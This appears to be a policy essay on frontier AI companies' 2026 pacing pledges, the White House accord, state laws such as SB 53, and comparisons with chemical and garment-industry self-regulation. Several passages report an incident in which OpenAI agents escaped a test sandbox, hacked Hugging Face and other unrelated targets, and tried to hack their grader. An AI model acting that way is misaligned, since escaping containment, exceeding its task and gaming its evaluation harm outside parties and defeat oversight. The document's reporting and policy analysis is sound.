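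OpenAI wanted governments rather than private companies to set the rules, according to *Anthropic is right*, an oracore.dev blog post about the exchange. Both companies' positions fit the belief that developers are locked in a race, since Anthropic could carry on until someone built a way to verify a pause, and OpenAI until a government acted.

On 28 July, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), with 1,134 signatures, a count that rose to 1,386 by mid-September. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they asked nothing of their employers.

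The letter's many senior signers included Amodei and several of his Anthropic co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, according to Fortune (2026). This was easy for them because governments would do most of the work it requested, and the companies would not have to change their training schedules.

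The letter may still have been useful. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because it would help establish "common knowledge" that developers might need to coordinate. In an assurance game, a developer is more likely to pause if it knows its rivals want to pause too. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

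That same month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and hacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. As Amodei later described it, the agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that no one had told them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the agents also tried to hack the system grading them. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people grew far more alarmed as further details came out. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that by 18 August, OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

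### The statements of 12 September

In early September, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). This went further than leaving the rules to governments.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed embedded evaluators first, then coordinated limits among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with China. Training would continue under pacing, but companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

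Amodei also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have learned little about alignment from studying them. He thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk.

Three rivals backed him the same day. The table gives their words as quoted in Berkowitz (2026), *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

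| Time (US Eastern) | Who | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| About 11 a.m. | Elon Musk, head of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | "Dario is right." |
| 12:30 p.m. | Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." |
| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind | "Dario's essay points towards the right path forward." Hassabis added that the details "need working through". |

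None of these statements includes a limit, a date or an action the speaker's own company would take. Musk's was the most surprising, because he had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman said elsewhere that he expected the shift towards safety to have downsides but thought it worthwhile. He also said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

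Amodei argued in his essay that American companies could slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese ones, because otherwise Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead.

### What the White House accord asks for

Leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. They were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The name comes from President Trump, who ordered federal agencies that day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

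- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep the model from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

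None of the four layers limits how fast a company can build. Press accounts of the one-page accord mention no deadline or penalty. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

Deutscher (2026) reported in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies had already adopted several of these practices. Deutscher also pointed out that existing controls sometimes fail. For example, the model behind the Hugging Face breach had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet.

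Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can also decide how much oversight to accept. An auditor could confirm that a company's controls work as intended without asking whether the company should be training the model at all. The Seoul pledge was stronger on this point, because signatories promised to stop if they could not keep a severe risk below their own threshold.

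The accord is stronger on governance than most safety frameworks, which gave internal auditors no role when SaferAI assessed them in 2025. A board committee that hears from auditors directly could also catch problems that executives ignore. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

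The signers disagreed with some of the president's allies about how much the accord had settled. Amodei called it only "a start". Zuckerberg also called it a start, and something "the whole industry could come to", in remarks quoted in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Under the terms, as Basu summed them up, companies were to press ahead and police themselves.

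### What the companies did next

Anthropic took the most specific steps, which Amodei announced on 30 November. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the wait as experimental.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and security. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if progress on safety was unsatisfactory by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

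Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead. He put the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, and six weeks is 12% to 23% of that.

The delay could be smaller than it looks. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post quoting the announcement, suspected that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the following weeks refining them anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause, and a third thought Amodei would not sacrifice the company's reputation for so little. An embedded evaluator could help settle the question by checking when Anthropic had originally planned to begin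 its next pretraining run.

OpenAI's most direct step was its training pause in August, but it still released models it had already trained. It had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, and it announced a broad set of new products on the day of the accord. In November it admitted its first embedded assessors, on narrower terms than Anthropic's. Altman also took staff through three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. The article stressed how hard it would be to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

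Google's limited release of Gemini 4 Argon kept a powerful model from most of the public for a while, but it does not show that Google slowed any of its training. It is less clear what Meta and SpaceXAI have done beyond signing the accord.

The last part of Amodei's plan, coordination with China, also had a small result. He credited the White House with steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help the two governments respond to an accident, but neither could use it to track how fast the other's companies were moving.

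### How much time would the waiting periods add?

Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require at first. Under his proposal, a qualified agency could then lengthen the wait substantially. The aim is to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without people intervening in or understanding the process.

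In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström, who thinks developers should stop altogether, calculates how much delay Anthropic's promise would add. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days. The same calculation for Amodei's proposed law gives 360 to 540 days.

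These totals are based on six generations, which Häggström considers optimistic, meaning there could be fewer. He also assumes that nothing useful happens during each wait, but researchers could keep working with the previous model. If they worked at 80% of the speed the new model would allow, a 14-day wait would set them back by only 2.8 days. The 80% figure is invented, and the table applies it to each proposal, including the AI Futures Project's idea of a nine-month wait.

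| Wait after each model | Time added over six generations if research stops | Time added if the previous model keeps research at 80% speed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's experiment) | 84 days | 17 days |
| 60 days (low end of Amodei's proposed law) | 360 days | 72 days |
| 90 days (high end) | 540 days | 108 days |
| About 270 days (AI Futures Project) | 1,620 days | 324 days |

The wait slows research more when a new model is much better at research than the one before. If researchers worked only a tenth as fast with the previous model as with the new one, a 60-day wait would set them back 54 days. The rule would therefore slow progress most if recursive self-improvement took off, which is when Amodei most wants to slow it, and would have little effect while each model was only slightly better than the last.

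A company can also use the waiting period for safety tests it would have run anyway. If those tests already took two weeks, and the company would not have used the model for research until they finished, a 14-day rule would add no delay.

The calculation of Anthropic's own wait leaves out its rivals. If OpenAI or Google reached the dangerous point first, Anthropic's 84-day wait would not delay that at all. A law would solve this problem within the United States but not in China. Amodei puts the American lead at 6 to 12 months, so if Chinese developers kept their pace, a 360-day wait would use up roughly all of it even at the top of that range. By Amodei's reasoning, the longer waits would then need either stronger export controls or an agreement with China before the sixth generation.

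### Too little, or a bid for advantage?

Häggström objects mainly on moral grounds. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever its rivals do. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading about the 14 days, he thought 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure.

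Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, defended Anthropic with rough numbers. He supposed that AI has about an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic wins the race, but only 60% if another company does. If Anthropic stopped alone, that chance would then fall by 20 percentage points.

This argument depends on how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals and whether they would follow if it stopped, both of which critics dispute. Suppose a stop by Anthropic would persuade everyone else to stop with probability *x*, and that a universal stop is certain to be safe. Stopping alone then gives a (60 + 40*x*)% chance of a good result, which is better than the 80% chance from continuing only if *x* is above one half. If rivals had a 75% chance of developing AI safely instead of 60%, *x* would only need to exceed one fifth. This calculation leaves out the benefits of AI that a universal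 stop would forgo, so Amodei would require a higher *x*. Mowshowitz would probably accept a lower one, since he considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate.

Others objected to pacing by the calendar. The AI Futures Project regards rules about time or computing power as imperfect stand-ins for the real goal of lowering risk. It would prefer a rule that caps the risk itself, for example at 1% existential risk per month, with outside assessors judging whether a company had exceeded the limit. A company that kept to that limit could still build up a risk of about 11% over a year. The project concedes that such a rule would take longer to prepare and might be hard to carry out well. Amodei's proposals for legislation include a similar rule, which would block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

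Sacks raised a different objection on the night of the September statements. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they didn't, people would know this was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. The website oracore.dev describes a related worry that a coordinated slowdown could become a cartel that shuts out smaller companies.

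Anthropic has since partly met the dare. It delayed a training run and adopted a waiting period, though no law required either. But its waiting period is 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest wait it wants the law to impose, so it has accepted on its own only a small part of the proposed burden.

The details of Amodei's proposal also count against the charge. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, he wants federal law to set a minimum that most state laws could exceed, and he wants companies to stay liable for harm even if they follow the rules. A company trying to capture its regulator would more naturally ask for weak federal rules that replaced stricter state ones. The waiting period would also seem to affect the developer with the most capable model first. Still, if every company near the frontier had to wait equally long, the leader would keep its lead. The proposal is compatible with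 Anthropic's commercial interests even if Amodei is sincere.

### What moved the companies?

Faster AI progress best explains the order of events. Anthropic was already warning about recursive self-improvement in June, before OpenAI disclosed the hacking, and the employees gave the same reason in July. In September, Amodei gave faster progress as the first of two reasons for changing his mind. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. METR later found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, which supports his claim.

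The hacking incident was Amodei's other reason, and it has the clearest link to an actual slowdown. OpenAI paused training in response to a model escaping its test environment. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, and wrote that every developer should act as if the incident had happened to it. Fortune reports that the run of rogue AI incidents also prompted the employees' letter. The incidents may have led some employees to sign, but the letter mentions only the risk from automated research.

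Staff pressure probably mattered more at OpenAI than at Anthropic. Altman suggested a coordinated pause to his employees after resignations and widely shared warnings from former researchers. At Anthropic, the chief executive and several co-founders signed the July letter, so it is hard to treat it as pressure from staff. The letter may even have helped them by showing that staff at rival companies wanted the same thing.

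Commercial and political interests could also explain the evidence. Berkowitz argued that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it did not choose. Data centres were unpopular, the midterm elections were 51 days away, and members of Congress were urging the Speaker to keep the House in session to act on AI. Fortune described Anthropic and OpenAI as competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers. Companies with that aim would choose short, well-publicised delays, and Anthropic's measures fit that description fairly well.

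The financial evidence is mixed. Fudan University noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares days before its June post. Anthropic's shares closed almost 16% higher on the day Amodei announced the training delay, so looking careful did not hurt it with investors. OpenAI gave up more by postponing its share sale, although it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. It was also short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Cutting back on training may hurt a company in that position less, if it can use some of the same chips to serve customers.

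Protest is the explanation with the weakest evidence. Amodei's September essay gives two reasons for slowing down, and neither is public pressure, although a chief executive might not admit to yielding to protesters. The marches may have influenced the companies indirectly, through employees and politicians. But by September the companies had stronger reasons to act, and they would probably have made much the same statements without the marches.

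## Do voluntary pledges lead to binding rules or take their place?

A voluntary pledge can help lead to a law. Legislators can copy its definitions, and companies that keep it hire staff and form habits that make a legal duty easier to meet. Those companies also gain a reason to want their rivals bound. But a pledge can take the place of a law if companies and governments cite it as proof that the problem is already being handled. Both have happened with AI. California, New York and the European Union have turned safety frameworks into legal duties, while the US government twice chose a voluntary arrangement in 2026.

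### How safety frameworks became law

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, grew directly out of what companies were already doing. In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that the major developers had made publishing frameworks "an industry best practice", but that some reported too little to protect the public. Since January 2026, the law has required any developer with annual revenue above $500 million that trains a frontier model to publish a framework and comply with it.

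Governor Newsom called California's SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. In December 2025, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amendments brought the act into line with California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since passed a similar law.

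In the EU, by contrast, negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, five months before the Seoul pledge, so the pledge cannot have prompted it. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks but gives little detail. A code of practice published in July 2025 supplied the detail and borrowed much of its structure from companies' frameworks. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still show that it complies with the Act.

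| | Voluntary practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Twelve of twenty Seoul signatories published one | Must publish it and comply with it | Must publish it and comply with it | Must give it to the EU's AI Office |
| Report on a new model | Often late | Due by the day of release | Much as in California | Due to the AI Office by release, with short extensions |
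| Danger thresholds | Company chooses | Company chooses | Company chooses | Company chooses, but must cover four listed risks |
| Duty to stop | Promised in Seoul if a risk stays intolerable | None, unless the company's own framework has one | None, unless the company's own framework has one | Signatories agree not to proceed if a risk is unacceptable |
| Reporting serious incidents | Company decides | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
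| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, reportedly rising to $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The laws close several gaps in voluntary reporting. Under SB 53, Google could not lawfully release a new frontier model and wait 22 days to publish its test results. The law treats a model as deployed once any third party can use it, so its wording covers a limited release like that of Gemini 4 Argon. Developers must also send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use only in-house. Staff who work on serious risks can report their concerns to the attorney general, an option that Anthropic's own policy does not provide.

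American law has not made the promise to stop binding. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model, but it does not require the company to withhold the model at any level of risk. A company must follow its own framework, but it can rewrite that framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause, which the law allowed.

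### Penalties and enforcement so far

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 exceeded $1 million every eight minutes. A developer that thought a violation would gain it even a day on its rivals would hardly notice a $1 million fine, although a finding that it broke the law could hurt it with customers and staff. The European maximum of 3% of annual revenue is far more serious. For Anthropic, that would be about $2 billion, based on $68 billion in revenue over a full year at the third-quarter rate. The European Commission has been able to impose such fines since August 2026 but is not publicly known to have fined a developer yet.

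The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks of its taking effect. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a watchdog had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The watchdog argued that OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk without adding the safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and read the relevant passage as requiring those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. California is not publicly known to have acted on the complaint. Because SB 53 holds companies to safety frameworks they write themselves, a company can write ambiguous rules that a regulator must then interpret and prove were broken.

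A harder test came in July, when hundreds of AI agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, so OpenAI had no duty under the law to report it. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts only if it is catastrophic, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. Deception by a model can count only if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

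California sued OpenAI anyway in November. The Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by testing dangerous models in a flawed environment, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The title page cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance instead of SB 53's penalty clause. SB 53 might still matter, because an unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another law. But the most serious legal action against a frontier developer so far relies mainly on general laws that predate any AI company's pledge.

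### Companies that signed pledges and fought bills

By August 2024, three months after signing the Seoul pledge, OpenAI, Google and Meta were all opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have forbidden a developer to release a model posing an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The bill's requirement was close to what they had promised in Seoul. The main difference was that a court, rather than the company, would have made the final decision on whether a risk was acceptable. The companies had other objections, such as the burden on open-weight models and a preference for federal rules. Eight California members of Congress also opposed the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in September.

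Other signatories responded differently to SB 1047. Anthropic asked for amendments and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI had also signed in Seoul, supported the bill. Signing a pledge is therefore weak evidence of whether a company will accept a law on the same subject.

SB 53 was the milder successor. It began as a narrower bill, and its author, Scott Wiener, expanded it in July 2025 using recommendations from experts whom Newsom had convened, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. It then lost some of its force. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes this to lobbying by the technology industry. An early version would have required annual outside audits from 2030, as the drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show, but the final law requires none. An analysis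 for the California Legislature lists later cuts:

- lawmakers reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- contractors lost their protection as whistleblowers;
- the public lost access to risk assessments of models that companies use only in-house;
- some kinds of incident now count only if they cause actual harm.

The last of these changes helps explain why the law did not cover the Hugging Face attack. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted on its own in a way that raised the risk of a critical harm, and that requirement might well have applied to the attack. Pho reports that Wiener considers the veto a mistake.

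OpenAI gave the clearest example of a company offering a pledge in place of a law. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, it proposed that California treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law, SB 53, includes only a much narrower version of this proposal. California may accept a federal standard for reporting incidents if it is about as strict as the state's own, and a company that chooses the federal standard and breaks it also violates SB 53.

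A year later, after its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, the law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI had probably found the law easy to comply with, which would support the idea that habits formed under light rules make stricter rules more acceptable. But OpenAI was also under investigation and had an obvious reason to look cooperative.

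Anthropic is the best example of a company that wants the law to require its rivals to do what it already does. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that the company had supported the laws in California, New York and Illinois, and that transparency had been the right demand while the risks were still unclear. He now wants outside testing to be mandatory and the government to have the power to block releases. Anthropic also gave $20 million to a group that favours AI safeguards, while Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund a political group that opposed the sponsor of the RAISE Act in his run for Congress. Brockman later signed the White House accord for OpenAI.

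### Washington's preference for voluntary rules

US federal policy shows that a binding rule can give way to the voluntary pledges it was supposed to replace. Wang and colleagues note that the White House commitments of 2023 were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues. Within months, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their test results with the government. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but the commitments remained in place.

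In June 2026, Trump created a voluntary version of the abolished requirement. Under the new executive order, developers can give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but the White House shelved it after the industry objected, according to PPC Land. Trump said he cancelled the first signing because he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the final order.

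The order also states that nothing in its section on releasing frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit. Congress could still require one, but the clause shows that the administration wanted to avoid it. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations, whose analysis PPC Land summarises, expected American developers to take part "if only to forestall more invasive regulation later". In the same article, the consultant Craig McDonogh made the opposite prediction, that voluntary review tends to become expected, then standard, then compulsory, especially if a model that skipped it causes harm. Not enough time has passed to test either prediction.

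The White House accord of September 2026 served the same purpose. Basu says it formalised self-regulation as Washington's response to a series of AI safety failures, and Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The administration was still considering whether to turn the accord into laws or regulations, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

The accord did not stop states from regulating AI. Newsom signed further AI bills within a day or so of the ceremony, and WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that two new laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, made California the third state with a recognised system for independent AI audits. The California Attorney General's Office subpoenaed OpenAI that same week. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* also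 notes reports of a widening federal investigation of OpenAI and other developers.

Voluntary pledges would replace law most fully if Congress cancelled state AI rules and put only voluntary ones in their place. The administration has moved in that direction. In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). By the following March, the White House was urging Congress to override such laws, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports. Any federal law that did so would override SB 53.

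Congress had passed no frontier AI law by early December 2026, but the proposals before it had become much stronger. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards;
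- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model;
- the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The third proposal would require something close to the embedded evaluators that Anthropic had offered to admit only that September. This supports the view that a voluntary practice gives legislators something to copy, but it doesn't show that the practice makes them more likely to act. The hacking incidents and the companies' own warnings better explain why Congress was considering such strong bills in 2026, more than three years after the first White House commitments.

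SB 53's supporters hope it will produce evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act early and may leave society exposed if they act late. A disclosure law gives them facts they can use to write a better law. By that standard, the decision that the Hugging Face attack was not reportable was a serious failure. Singer and colleagues say California needs to ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents.

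### Two precedents from other industries

The American chemical industry launched Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's main trade association required its members to adopt codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety. For its first decade or so, the programme had no outside certification, and the association did not expel companies for ignoring the codes.

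King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, with non-members across more than 3,000 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared them with the level expected for its size and type. Dirtier companies were more likely to join. Members then improved no faster than non-members, and by some estimates more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

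Companies that join a programme may differ from those that don't in ways that also affect pollution, so later researchers tried to correct for this. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, estimated that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in a companion paper, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, they found that joining prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. One plausible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people. AI developers may similarly keep promises to protect their models from theft more reliably than promises that mainly protect outsiders.

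Responsible Care did not prevent regulation either. Congress strengthened the Clean Air Act in 1990 and required plants to plan for accidental releases. Researchers could test the programme only because a 1986 law had forced plants to publish their emissions. Mandatory disclosure can therefore make a voluntary pledge testable, which is an argument for laws like SB 53 even when they require little else.

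Clothing brands took a much stronger approach in Bangladesh. In 2012, the American company PVH and the German retailer Tchibo signed a factory safety agreement that would take effect only once four companies had joined. No others had joined by 24 April 2013, when the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Within about a month, dozens of competing brands had signed an expanded version, the Bangladesh Accord, and more than 200 eventually joined.

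The Accord was a five-year contract between the brands and trade unions. Independent engineers inspected some 1,600 factories and published their findings. Brands had to help make repairs affordable and to stop buying from factories that refused to carry them out. Unions could take a brand to arbitration and enforce the award in court. They brought two cases in 2016, and one brand settled for $2.3 million. By the end of 2018, factories had fixed about 90% of the hazards from the first inspections.

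Legal force may not explain all of this success. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies set up a separate scheme that unions had no comparable power to enforce, and it reported completing 93% of repairs. The two schemes shared many factories, though, so the Accord probably led to some of those repairs.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Bangladesh Accord | AI pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
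| Legal force | None beyond the association's own rules | Binding contract | None |
| Who checked | Mostly the companies themselves | Independent engineers, with public reports on each factory | Evaluators whom each company chooses |
| Who could punish a breach | The trade association, which did not | Unions, through arbitration | Nobody, except through bad publicity |
| Who had to change | Members | Mainly the brands' suppliers | Members |

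The AI pledges look more like Responsible Care. Companies can sign them for their reputation, and no outsider has the right to enforce them. The White House accord improves on the early version of Responsible Care by asking for an outside auditor, and the evaluators now inside Anthropic and OpenAI resemble the Bangladeshi inspectors in some respects. But AI lacks a party like the unions, with its own interest in safety and a contract it can take to arbitration. Developers could create one by giving an independent body the right to enforce their promises on testing and access.

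The Accord is a weaker precedent for a pause. Brands could meet its terms and still compete over clothes and prices, and much of the repair work fell on their suppliers, whereas a developer that pauses has to hold back its own main product. It also took a disaster to bring the Accord into force, although the conditional agreement was already written and could be expanded.

### Do radical demands help moderate ones?

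Some campaigners want a disclosure law, while others in the same movement want to shut AI companies down. The radicals might make the moderate demands look reasonable, or they might discredit the whole movement.

*Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement, and some also read about a radical one. The moderate group gained support when the radicals used extreme tactics, such as destroying property, because it looked less radical by comparison. It did not gain support when the radicals pursued a radical agenda by ordinary means.

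Evidence from real protests is broadly similar. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a disruptive climate group, blocked a motorway. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to increase their support for Friends of the Earth. The rise is small, and public support alone does not change the law.

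Most radical AI campaigners have so far combined an extreme demand with peaceful tactics. If the experimental results carry over, a bill like Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence will do little by itself to increase public support for a disclosure law. Legislators may respond differently from the public because they have to choose between bills. Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing the stricter SB 1047, and that veto may have made it easier for him to sign a milder bill. But SB 53 also required much less of companies, which alone could explain why he signed it.
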